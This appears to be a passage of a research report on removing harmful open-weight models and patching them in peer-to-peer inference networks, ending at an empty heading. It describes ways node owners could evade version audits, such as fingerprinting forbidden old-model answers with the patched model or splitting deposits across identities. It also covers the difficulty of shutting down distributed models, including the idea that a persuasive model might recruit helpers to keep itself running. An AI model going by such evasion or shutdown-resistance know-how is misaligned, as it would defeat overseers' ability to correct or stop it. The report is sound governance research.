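Women were the targets of 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Few of the people pictured were recognisable public figures, although some may have been AI-generated.

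Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content. But it could also be too high. Every request failed, and users seeking sexual content might have reworded theirs and tried again several times, whereas someone who wanted to remove a background might have gone straight to another tool. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they couldn't count people. Even if the true share were half as large, these demos would still receive hundreds of abusive requests a week.

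Hugging Face's policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. But an image model cannot determine whether the person in a photograph consented, and the same model can be used to restore an old family picture. Detecting abuse therefore takes more than a nudity filter. In a follow-up, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) proposed checking whether the output is sexual and whether it keeps the face from the original photograph. They built a system that runs both checks on Hugging Face Spaces and found several that could undress people in photographs.

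Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that Hugging Face can moderate Spaces, despite some critics' objection that each one runs whatever code its maker wrote. They report that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use the same framework, Gradio, and that a program can send test requests to almost any Gradio demo. They concede that the check depends on an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be. It would also miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed and celebrity fakes made without an input photograph.

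Because Hugging Face hosts the Spaces, it can disable a demo for everyone or require a filter that still allows harmless uses. Neither step affects the underlying model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run privately. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to do this as the legal risk of sharing such images grows.

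### Where removed models go

A model removed from one registry may reappear on another. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The publication Transformer traced one prolific uploader to a project that archives Civitai's models. When Transformer's article appeared, Hugging Face had not banned that account or the others the publication had reviewed.

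A mirror is a copy kept at a second location, and many mirrors have nothing to do with takedowns. KakaoWork's *image-gen-gguf*, for example, holds exact copies of the files that a desktop program needs, so that the program doesn't break if the originals change. Like a pinned revision, such a mirror doesn't get patches until its owner replaces the files.

A registry can find exact copies of a removed model fairly easily by searching its site for files with the same digital fingerprints, and it can block new uploads that match. Altered or compressed copies have different fingerprints, so the registry has to compare their weights with the original's, which is slower but can reveal that they were derived from it.

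Removing a model from a file-sharing network is harder because there is no central store of files. BitTorrent, the best-known system, divides a file into pieces that users send one another. A computer called a tracker helps them find one another but doesn't have to hold the file. The model stays available as long as the participants have all the pieces between them, even if the original uploader has left.

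LibreAGI is a members-only tracker for open-weight models. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, describes it approvingly as an archive for models at risk of disappearing. On 30 November 2026 its public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them with their refusals removed, according to PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026). The fingerprints of all 33 matched the originals on Hugging Face, but the catalogue listed four compressed models under a more permissive licence than their original pages did.

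The archive is still tiny. In July, Hugging Face had about 280 models with such tags for every stripped model in the archive, and 30 of the archive's 33 entries came from Alibaba's Qwen family. But the whole catalogue took up about 936 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, so storage costs wouldn't stop it from growing. Members earn credit for sharing files, and they get four times the basic rate for a model with only one remaining copy, so a takedown that made a model scarce would increase the reward for preserving it.

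All 30 repositories that the LibreAGI archive's entries came from were still on Hugging Face, ungated, on 1 December, so anyone could get the same files more easily there. The archive is evidence that people are preparing for takedowns, but it doesn't show how many users would download a model from a file-sharing network after one.

If an obscure model disappears before anyone else has saved it, no one else can mirror it, and it is gone. Removal after thousands of downloads can't achieve this, so registries have good reason to act quickly on complaints about new uploads.

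### Who a takedown stops

The cases on Hugging Face fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s view that deletion hinders casual users much more than determined ones. A casual user downloads a popular model from a familiar site. Once the page is gone, that person has to learn that the model exists, find a copy elsewhere and decide whether to trust it. A determined user may already have the weights, or can abliterate the original model again.

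How much removing a model from public download helps depends on the harm. Someone who uses a free browser demo to make fake nudes of a classmate may give up if the demo is gone, and each person who gives up may mean one fewer victim. Removal helps less against cyberattacks, because a single skilled group with a copy of the model can attack thousands of targets, and stopping casual users doesn't protect those targets from the group. AI may be narrowing this difference, since a capable model lets less skilled people attempt attacks, and a takedown is most likely to stop those people.

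The availability of substitutes matters just as much. For one removed model, a simple estimate is:

fewer people with such a model = D × (1 − s)

D is the number of people who would have downloaded the model in a given period, and s is the share of them who get an equivalent model elsewhere. Suppose D is 1,000 in a month, of whom 900 are casual users and 100 are determined.

| Hypothetical takedown | Casual users who still get one | Determined users who still get one | s | Fewer people with such a model |
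|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registry removes one model and leaves similar ones | 810 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0.91 | 90 |
| The registry removes the similar ones too | 270 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 0.365 | 635 |

The October removal of one GLM-5.3 version looks much more like the first row. In this example, a consistent policy could have a large effect on casual users but would stop only five of the determined users.

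Removal also has a downside for safety. People who already have the model lose the page where its developer could have posted a corrected version or a warning, and those who turn to a mirror may get files that someone has tampered with. This hardly matters for a model built to attack people, but if a useful model has a repairable flaw, removal can leave the people who most want a fix without an easy way to get one.

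### How to measure the effect

Hugging Face could publish weekly downloads for a group of comparable models before and after a takedown. If the total barely fell, most users had switched to a similar model. Download counts for the removed model alone would be misleading, because they fall to zero even if every user switches. Researchers could also search other registries for the removed files' hashes and count how many people share the files on file-sharing networks, though they would miss sharing within private groups.

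A fairer comparison would randomize the order of removal. If Hugging Face had decided to remove 200 models, it could spread the removals over eight weeks and compare the models already removed with those still available, much as the Heartbleed researchers compared operators they had warned with those they hadn't. It would have to remove each group of close substitutes together, since users of a removed model might otherwise switch to one still available. It should also exclude from the comparison any model dangerous enough to need immediate removal.

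Researchers could test how hard it is to find a withdrawn model by withdrawing a harmless one and asking volunteers with different levels of skill to find a working copy. If most beginners failed after an hour and most programmers succeeded in ten minutes, that would measure the gap between casual and determined users. For image tools, AI Forensics could run its decoy Spaces again after Hugging Face had disabled the worst demos. It would also need traffic figures for the whole site, since requests to the decoys might rise simply because users had fewer demos to choose from.

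## Peer-to-peer inference networks: choosing and checking the model version

A peer-to-peer inference network can keep serving a model after a registry deletes it. Whether a fix reaches the network's users depends on who chooses the model version and whether anyone can tell which version a node ran.

### One request, from question to answer

Petals is an early design that let researchers and volunteers jointly run models too large for any one member's graphics card. A language model is a stack of blocks, each working on the output of the one before, and a Petals node holds a few consecutive blocks. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) explains how a request gets through such a network.

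Each node announces its blocks and its speed in a distributed hash table, a directory the nodes maintain together without a central server. The user's program, called the client, measures how quickly each node responds and works out the fastest chain that covers every block. It turns the user's text into numbers and sends them to the first node. Each node runs its blocks and passes a few kilobytes of results to the next. The client turns the last node's output into a token, which is a word or part of one, and the process repeats for the next token. If a node drops out during an answer, the client finds another with the same blocks and resends the data the new node needs.

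The researchers tried this with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on 14 machines across Europe and North America. It produced 0.83 tokens per second, which is slow for a conversation but more than four times the theoretical maximum for a single machine swapping the model in and out of memory.

A newcomer needs the address of at least one node already in the network. The Petals software has a built-in list of such addresses for its public network, according to the notes for Petals' health monitor. The network can answer a request only while volunteers keep at least one node online for every block of the model.

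Other networks give each node a whole model, so there is no chain. In BeeNet, the live network that Lin and Zhang describe, a gateway sends the request to a machine that already has the model loaded, and the machine returns the answer with a signed proof of completion. Some designs have no central scheduler. In *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026), each node estimates which of its peers have already processed the same opening text and can reuse that work. The estimates may be out of date, but this affects only speed. A node that installs new weights to patch a flaw has to discard its stored work, because the old weights produced it.

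### Who chooses the weights

In Petals, the user chooses the model version. *Petals* (2022) shows a short program in which the client specifies a model, and the nodes that serve that model form a chain to run it. Node owners decide what to serve, and the client software's developer can suggest a default. A user can therefore stay on a flawed version for as long as enough owners serve it.

Petals nodes never change their own weights for a client. Users who fine-tune a model keep the adapter on their own machines. If a patch comes as an adapter or a learned prefix, a user could apply it without waiting for any node owner, but it would protect only users who load it.

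*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that lets each node choose which model to run. Nodes running different models answer the same question, then rank one another's answers by comparing them in pairs. The network combines the rankings, giving more weight to nodes with a good reputation. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, this method scored 85.9%, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among the same models.

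Such a network has no required model version that someone could update. If one model has a flaw, the other nodes may outvote it, which helps against harmful errors in ordinary use. Larin and colleagues report that noisy or manipulative prompts lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.12%, compared with 6.2% for a single model. But they measured correct answers, not refusals. A node's reputation depends partly on whether its rankings agree with the consensus. If a few owners install a refusal update and their nodes start ranking refusals above harmful answers, those nodes could lose influence until most of the others have updated too.

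POKT Network also let the owners of the machines choose which model to run. In the design described in *Decentralized AI* (Olshansky, Rodríguez Colmeiro and Li, 2024), anyone could offer any model, while gateways routed requests and tested quality by posing as ordinary users. Olshansky and colleagues criticised centralised services because a company can change a model's performance on its own authority, but a developer with an urgent patch would want that power.

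*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinator or a group of peers publishes the current weights of each block during training, and participants build on them. A correction to the model could spread the same way.

Cocoon is the clearest case of a network in which one team chooses the models that independently owned machines run. Telegram launched it in 2025 so that owners of graphics cards could rent them out, according to AlternativeTo's *Telegram launches Cocoon, a decentralized confidential AI network on TON Blockchain* (2025). Clients send requests to proxies, which pass them to the owners' machines. COCOON's *Smart Contracts and Payment System* describes a root contract, a public record on a blockchain, that lists the supported model hashes and the approved software images. The Cocoon team currently controls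 that contract and, according to COCOON, also runs the proxies. The team could probably move the whole network to a patched version by replacing one model hash with another. It plans to hand control to a wider group later.

| Network | Who chooses the version | How a patch could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Petals | The user, among the models that node owners serve | Owners load it and users request it |
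| Fortytwo | Each node owner | Owners update one by one |
| POKT Network (2024 design) | Each node owner; users and gateways choose among the offers | Owners offer it and gateways prefer it |
| BeeNet | The user, among the models that the gateway accepts | The gateway stops accepting jobs for the old version |
| Cocoon | The team that controls the root contract | The team changes the list of hashes |

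### When one party can still force an update

Lin and Zhang divide control of an inference network into four powers: owning the machines, writing the record of what happened, judging whether the work was honest, and releasing payment. They want one organisation to run the network at first and hand over these powers in stages. The stage a network has reached shows who could still impose a patch.

| Stage | Power that passes to participants | Can one party still force an update? |
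|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owning the machines | Yes. The maintainers send out the jobs, run the audits and release the pay, so they can cut off the old version |
| 2 | Writing the record, in a log that outsiders monitor | Yes, but outsiders can detect an attempt to hide or rewrite what happened |
| 3 | Judging work, through auditors outside the gateway | Partly. The maintainers can stop sending jobs for the old version, but they can't declare an owner a cheat on their own |
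| 4 | Releasing payment, under rules that several gateways share | No. Another gateway can keep sending jobs for the old version and paying for them |

BeeNet is at the first stage. Independent owners supply the machines, but BeeNet's maintainers run the replay audits and hold each payment for seven days. If a developer published a fix, the maintainers could remove the old weights from the gateway, and every paying customer would lose access to them through BeeNet. The machine owners would still have the old weights and could serve them elsewhere.

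Lin and Zhang's list doesn't include the power to choose a model version. In their design, that choice depends partly on the audit contract. This contract is the published set of rules for checking a given model, and it includes the digest of the model's weights. They suggest that model developers could write these contracts. A developer might then keep some influence at the fourth stage, when nobody runs the whole network, but only if the gateways adopted the revised contract.

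Each handover protects owners and users from a dishonest maintainer, but by the fourth stage the network has lost its emergency switch. The gateways could keep a limited one by all agreeing to stop accepting any version that, say, four of five named organisations declare unsafe. They would have to agree on this before an emergency, while nobody knows whose preferred model it will affect.

### When a patch arrives

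Suppose a developer patches a model with 70 billion weights and publishes the digest of the new version. The network's maintainers add it to the list of accepted models, and each node owner has to download the file, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The machines in the Petals test had connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. The download would take about three hours at the slowest speed and 19 minutes at the fastest, if the connection carried no other traffic. An 80-megabyte adapter would download in seconds.

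Some nodes will have the new version hours before others, so the network needs a changeover time. Until then, the gateway can send each request to a node with the version the job specifies. Afterwards, it can refuse jobs for the old digest. An owner who accepted a job under the old digest just before the changeover hasn't cheated, and the signed record should protect them from a penalty.

A client that builds a chain of nodes might combine blocks from both versions if two owners have installed the patch and a third hasn't. The mixture might run without an error message and give answers that nobody has tested. A network like Petals should list the patched model under a new name or digest, so that clients never combine the two versions.

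If some owners reject the patch and keep serving the old version, the network forks. A fork is much less disruptive here than in a cryptocurrency, because users of an inference network don't need to get the same answer or even use the same model. Both versions can therefore keep running indefinitely. Even if most nodes are patched, anyone who sends requests to an unpatched node is still exposed to the flaw.

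A few machines can keep the old version available. Lin and Zhang calculate that three home machines, each online 90% of the time, would together keep a model available 99.9% of the time if their failures were independent, though they warn that real failures often coincide. A small group can also run a model that is split into blocks. Borzunov and colleagues ran a compressed Llama 2 with 70 billion weights on three machines with one modest graphics card each, at about two tokens per second. If every node with a particular block switches to the new version, the old version can't run until other nodes take over that block, which Petals nodes do automatically when they have room.

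Most users will probably follow the default in their client or gateway, so changing that default is the most effective way for maintainers to get the fix to people who want it or don't care. People who want the old version's answers can change a setting or install a client that still connects to the old nodes.

### Checking which version a node ran

A node that lists the patched version may still run the old one. This kind of substitution already happens among commercial hosts. *One Token Is Enough* cites a test in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match the developer's weights, though some of these mismatches may be honest mistakes. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. That readiness assumes the deployer cooperates, and in a peer-to-peer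 network every node owner is a deployer.

Customers can check the text they receive for signs of a substituted model, without help from the node. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) takes this approach. A network can require more from its nodes and has roughly four methods to choose from.

An auditor can re-run a sample of finished requests on the required model and compare the answers. But answers can differ even when both runs use that model, because computers round numbers and different hardware rounds them in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software and always choosing the most likely token, produced 80 different answers.

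Karvonen and colleagues reduce this noise by having the node and the auditor share a seed, the number that determines the random choices in an answer. More than 98% of tokens then match. The auditor can process the whole answer at once instead of one token at a time, which is often three to five times as efficient. For each mismatch, it calculates how much higher the required model scored a different token than the one the node sent, and averages these gaps over many tokens.

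This method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and some became hard to detect when honest nodes used different graphics cards. On BeeNet, Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to two models, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, and got identical answers from each model every time. All their requests went to machines with the same hardware label, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen on a network of assorted home computers.

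A safety patch may be harder to detect than compression. A refusal update is meant to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so the old and new versions could agree on nearly every token of a recipe or a translation. Auditors would learn more from the dangerous requests on which the versions differ, but a node's owner may recognise these as tests. An auditor with both sets of weights could also compare how well each version fits a node's answers, instead of checking only the new one. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and software bugs, so the detection rate for a refusal update remains unmeasured.

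**Activation fingerprints.** A running model produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the node records the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens. It stores them as a polynomial, which takes about 8 bytes per token instead of 8,192 for the full list. The auditor runs the required model over the same text and checks whether its largest activations agree with the node's record.

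In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs on different hardware and software disagreed clearly on at most 28 of the 128 numbers, while different models disagreed on at least 125. TOPLOC rejects any run with more than 38 clear disagreements. It made no errors in these tests, and a check took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check untrusted machines while training a model, rewarding valid work and penalizing the rest. It reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the answers.

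TOPLOC has two weaknesses as a check on safety patches. Ong and colleagues say that slight updates from fine-tuning are significantly harder to detect than a change of model, and many safety patches are slight updates. The fingerprint also shows only that the required model has processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a node could produce the text by any method and then run the required model over it to make a valid fingerprint. A node's owner could therefore generate a forbidden answer with the old version and fingerprint it with the patched version.

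That trick saves no computing, so it wouldn't appeal to the cost-cutting cheats these methods were designed to catch. But an owner who wants to keep serving unrestricted answers may be willing to do the extra run. Replay with a shared seed handles this case better, because the patched model would have refused, so its tokens wouldn't match the ones served.

**Trusted hardware.** Some processors can run software in a protected area, measure what they loaded and sign a statement of the result, called an attestation. Cocoon relies on Intel's version, TDX. Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images* explains that anyone can rebuild the network's software from the source code and should get the same hash, so outsiders can check what an approved image contains.

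Attestation can cover the whole software image, so unlike activation fingerprints, it could also show that a node runs a safety filter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses protected hardware more sparingly, to recompute selected blocks of the model and compare the results with values the provider recorded earlier.

But relying on trusted hardware means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Nvidia's stated protections for the H100, a data-centre chip, do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Guards and locked doors help to prevent these attacks in a data centre, but in a peer-to-peer network the potential cheat has the machine at home and unlimited time to tamper with it. Requiring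 trusted hardware would also exclude owners whose machines don't have it.

A node can produce a cryptographic proof that a specific set of weights generated a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights or other private data, which matters less when the weights are public.

These proofs have become far cheaper but are still expensive. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a run of a model with 32 billion weights over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. BeeNet charges about $0.08 per million output tokens, or roughly 0.03 cents for 4,096, so such a proof would cost around 200 times as much as the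 answer. The two prices are for different models, but the gap is so large that a network would have to reserve these proofs for a small sample of answers or for disputes.

Another drawback of exactness is that Sable can't prove the usual calculation, because its rounding is unpredictable, so it replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In a test on Wikipedia text, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg also describes, handles a much larger model but also proves a whole-number version. By default, each of its proofs checks a single token.

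Song's system checks random parts of the ordinary calculation, so it doesn't need the substitute model. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer checking that they got the expensive model they paid for, but not for a safety patch, because the harmful part of an answer can be only a few sentences long. Lowering the limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make the proof about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also opens only a small part of the calculation, and the node needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its record of a run.

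| Method | Cost of a check | Main weakness for a safety patch |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed | One run of the required model over the text | The two versions may agree on most ordinary answers |
| TOPLOC fingerprint | 8 bytes per token and 81 milliseconds | Slight updates are hard to detect, and another model may have written the text |
| Trusted hardware | A suitable chip in every node | The owner can attack the machine physically |
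| Sable proof | 6.4 cents and 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | It covers a whole-number version of the model |

Replaying a random sample of requests with shared seeds is the best option for a network on a small budget. Auditors need the prompts for this, so users have to accept that a stranger may read some of them, though the node's owner can usually read them anyway.

### How many requests to audit

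Auditors can't replay everything, because that would roughly double the work. They only need to check often enough that cheating loses money on average.

Suppose a node gains g dollars by running the old version on one request. An auditor checks that request with probability p and, if the node cheated, detects it with probability d. The node then forfeits S dollars, made up of any deposit and the earnings the network hasn't yet paid out. The average profit from cheating on the request is:

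g − p × d × S

Cheating loses money on average if this is below zero:

p × d × S > g, or p > g / (d × S)

Suppose g is $0.002, d is 0.9 and S is $50. Then p has to exceed 0.002 / 45, or about 1 in 22,500. A node that handles 2,000 requests a day would face an audit about once every 11 days. For the audits to work, the node must not know in advance which requests auditors will check. Lin and Zhang's design selects the requests with a public random number that appears only after the node's receipt is in the log.

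They use the same condition, with S as the owner's deposit plus unpaid earnings. They find that about 0.32 replays per node per day are enough if the gain from cheating is at most the payment for the job, however many jobs the node handles. A busier node has more unpaid earnings to lose, so auditors can check a smaller share of its work.

The $50 stake is high for a network like BeeNet, which pays owners $0.056 per million output tokens and holds the money for a week. An owner would have to produce about 1,500 tokens per second all week to have $50 at stake. A machine serving one request at a time at 100 tokens per second would have only about $3.40 at stake, so the audit rate would have to rise to about 1 in 1,500.

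The gain, g, is harder to estimate. An old version of the same model uses about as much electricity as the new one, so an owner who keeps running it saves little except the trouble of updating. For most owners g may be close to zero, and they will update if reminded. But customers might pay extra for answers that the patched version refuses to give. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that their calculation counts only saved computing and that an owner may have other ways to profit. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two numbers at a time.

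| Hypothetical case | g | d | S | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $0.002 | 0.9 | $50 | 1 in 22,500 |
| Auditors rarely recognise the old version | $0.002 | 0.05 | $50 | 1 in 1,250 |
| The owner spreads the $50 over 100 identities | $0.002 | 0.9 | $0.50 | 1 in 225 |
| A customer pays $5 extra for a forbidden answer | $5 | 0.9 | $50 | 1 in 9 |
| Both of the last two | $5 | 0.9 | $0.50 | No rate is high enough |

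An owner who gets caught cheating can return under a new identity, which weakens the condition. In most open networks, a new identity is a new cryptographic key, which is free to make. The owner loses whatever the old identity had at stake, but that is little if they cheated early or divided their work among many identities.

Lin and Zhang propose auditing newcomers heavily. The network always checks a new node's first job, then checks less often as the node's unpaid earnings build up, which takes about 16 to 26 replays per identity. Fortytwo makes new nodes pass a set of test questions and gives them little influence until they have earned a reputation. Both measures make it harder to start again under a new identity, but they don't stop an owner who can earn $5 from a single answer. Stopping that owner would require a large deposit, which would keep out the students and hobbyists these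 networks hope to attract.

False accusations limit how severe a network can be. Let f be the probability that an auditor wrongly flags an honest job, r the payment per job, and ε the share of income that an honest owner will tolerate losing to mistakes. The owner loses p × f × S per job on average, which can't exceed ε × r. Combining this with the deterrence condition gives:

f / d ≤ ε × r / g

S no longer appears in the condition, so neither larger deposits nor longer waiting periods can make up for a poor test. If the gain equals the payment, owners tolerate a 1% loss and d is 0.9, auditors may wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs. If a subtle patch lowers d to 0.05, the limit falls to 0.05%, or one honest job in 2,000. Karvonen and colleagues tested their method at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a network would need a stricter threshold and probably more tokens per check, and appeals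 would also help.

### A verified version can still be unsafe

Like BeeNet's audits, all these checks pass a node that runs the required version, even if that version is flawed. A perfect audit system would therefore keep every node running the unsafe model until somebody changes the required digest.

The digest may also cover only the weights and leave out other parts of the safety system, in which case the network won't detect that an owner has switched off a separate filter or left out an adapter. TOPLOC detected replaced system prompts in every test, including one that only told the model to praise tacos, so it could help if the patch is a new system prompt. Ong and colleagues expect smaller changes to a prompt to be harder to catch.

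Even a correct digest can mislead when nodes run a whole-number version of a model. The developer might have tested the original model's refusals thoroughly, while the nodes prove that they are running a version that sometimes chooses different words. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Those tests don't measure refusals, so someone would have to repeat the safety tests on the version the nodes run.

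## Networks in which no participant can copy the whole model

Most of the networks in the last section run models with public weights, so an owner who dislikes a patch can keep the old version and serve it elsewhere. Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has proposed a network in which no participant could do this because none would have the complete weights. A patch to such a model could reach every user at once, but the model might be very hard to switch off if it turned out to be dangerous.

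### Long's proposal

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes Protocol Learning, in which many people contribute computers to train one model. Each node holds a shard of the model, and several nodes hold the same shard in case some drop out. Using the finished model requires access rights, which contributors receive in proportion to the computing power they supply and can use or sell.

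The rights have value only if there is no other way to use the model. A contributor who assembled the full weights could run them in a data centre more cheaply than the network can, and customers would go there instead. Long therefore requires the model to be unextractable, meaning that no person or group can get a usable copy with less computing than training a new one would take. The 2024 paper left the method for later work.

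Long thinks the network has to pay contributors because volunteers can't supply enough computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at less than a hundredth of the capacity of the chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Bitcoin mining, which pays its participants, used about 70 times as much electricity as those chips would.

### Scrambling the shards

Splitting up the weights isn't enough to protect them, because a contributor could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every shard. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes regularly changing the shards to prevent this, so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together.

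Suppose one shard multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 2, for a total of 12. The nodes pick a random number, say 3, then multiply the first shard by 3 and divide the second by 3. The shards now multiply by 18 and 2/3, which still gives 12. Next time the nodes pick 5, and the shards become 90 and 2/15. A thief who saved the first shard after the first change and the second shard after the second change has 18 and 2/15, which gives 2.4 instead of 12.

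In a real model the random number is a large matrix M:

V ← VM and U ← M⁻¹U

V is a matrix at the end of one shard, and U is a matrix at the start of the next. M and its inverse cancel, so the model's answers stay the same. The nodes then discard M.

After 10,000 such changes, two models with about half a billion and one billion weights predicted text as well as before. Scrambling every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3% and used 10% more memory. The researchers then combined mismatched shards of the larger model and tried to repair the result by fine-tuning. Reaching a fixed level of performance took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model to that level from scratch.

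That would deter most thieves, but it falls short of Long's original standard, which was more than 100%. The tests also ran on single machines, not on a network of machines run by strangers. Scrambling also doesn't prevent distillation, which doesn't require the weights.

### What Pluralis and others have trained

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger public run. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 contributor nodes and a group of Pluralis machines trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. Most contributors used consumer graphics cards. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in one place.

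The run differed greatly from the network Long had proposed. Avraham and colleagues say that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The model had seven shards, and contributors could hold only the middle five, which together contained 20 of its 32 layers. Pluralis alone ran the first and last shards, and it also had four nodes on each of the others, so it could have assembled the whole model. At one point in May, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing, though contributors' share later grew.

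The run doesn't appear to have used scrambling. It trained with AdamW, a common method for updating weights that Long and colleagues avoided because it stores information their technique can't convert. Contributors couldn't get the full model because the company controlled both ends.

Other groups have trained models across continents without trying to hide the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that Prime Intellect and Nous Research each did so with models of about 10 billion weights. Pluralis points out that every participant in such projects had an identical full copy. In September 2026 Pluralis trained a 13-billion-weight model on less text. Its *What is Agora?* describes this as a systems test in which nodes passed data directly to one another instead of through central machines.

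Nobody seems to have shown how to keep participants from extracting a model large enough to compete with commercial ones. The scrambling method has worked only on small models in simulation, and the public runs were for training, not for serving customers.

### The No-Off Problem

Long says the core risk of Protocol Learning is that such a model would be difficult to stop. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The argument that no one could shut down a protocol model this way rests on three premises.

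By design, the model keeps running as long as at least one node holds each shard, so it doesn't depend on any one machine. Pluralis-8B still depended on Pluralis, which could have stopped that run by switching off its own nodes. Pluralis also ran the service that admitted contributors and could refuse to renew their credentials.

**Nobody can order all the nodes to stop.** Kryś and colleagues explain that running even an open-weight model, if it is large and serves many users, still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres, where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might have no such place. In July 2025 they wrote that no training network was fully decentralised yet, though some aimed to be, and that nobody had a clear solution to the No-Off Problem. Some contributors, however, rent their machines from large cloud companies, which a government could order to disconnect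 those machines.

The owners won't stop by themselves, because a valuable model earns them money. Each has a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace anyone who leaves. Pluralis-8B provides some evidence of demand for places. It admitted about 60 contributor nodes at a time, but 612 internet addresses tried to join and only 208 got in. Successful applicants typically waited nearly six hours. Long adds that a sufficiently persuasive model might recruit helpers itself, though he admits such scenarios may seem speculative.

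If all three hold, stopping the model takes collective action. The model stops as soon as all the holders of any one shard leave, so Long overstates the requirement when he writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time.

Long also suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could join a training run and submit false results to ruin the model, accepting the loss of any deposits. This works only if the network checks its nodes imperfectly. If the checks are nearly perfect, Long thinks physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. Sabotage is also much less useful after training, when a bad node can spoil the answers it handles but can't damage the other nodes' weights.

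### How many nodes have to leave

Suppose a model has K shards with n holders each. Every node leaves with probability f, and nobody replaces it. A shard is lost only if all n holders leave, which has probability fⁿ. The model needs every shard, so:

chance that the model still runs = (1 − fⁿ)^K

With 20 shards and five holders each, the network has 100 nodes. If half leave, each shard has about a 3% chance of being lost, and the model has a 53% chance of surviving. If 80% leave, the model's chance is below 0.1%. The table compares this network with one that has twice as many holders per shard and one laid out like Pluralis-8B, which has seven shards, with 8 holders for the first, 16 for the last and about 15 for each of the others.

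| Share of nodes that leave | 20 shards, 5 holders each | 20 shards, 10 holders each | Pluralis-8B's layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 89% | 98% |
| 70% | 2.5% | 56% | 92% |
| 80% | 0.04% | 10% | 68% |

A boycott by most owners could therefore fail in a network with many holders per shard, and it is more likely to fail if newcomers replace those who leave. If newcomers in the five-holder network fill half the vacated places before any shard is lost, an 80% boycott has the effect of a 40% one, and the model's chance of surviving rises to 81%.

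The formula assumes that owners decide independently, which they often don't. A large group of contributors left Pluralis-8B at about the same time, and Avraham and colleagues mention a failure at a cloud company as one possible cause of such departures. Training recovered without intervention. But Pluralis owned all eight nodes with the first shard, so it could have stopped the network by itself, even though the network is very robust according to the table.

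A coordinated refusal also takes far fewer nodes than a random one. In the five-holder network, the five nodes out of 100 that hold the same shard can stop the model. They would have to find one another first, and Long and colleagues want the network to assign shards at random without telling nodes which ones they hold. If the five succeeded and deleted their shard, the model might be permanently lost. Nodes that had left earlier might have saved the shard, but scrambling would have made their copies useless.

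Adding holders makes the model harder to stop but easier to steal. Long and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of collecting a matching set of shards as roughly:

(c − 2) × (3pn)^K

Here c is the number of times the network has scrambled the shards, p is the share of nodes the thief controls, and n is the number of holders per shard. The suggested limit for 3pn is about 0.2. The network stays within that limit if the thief controls less than 1.3% of the nodes when each shard has five holders, or less than about 0.4% when each has 15.

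### A patch with no outside copies

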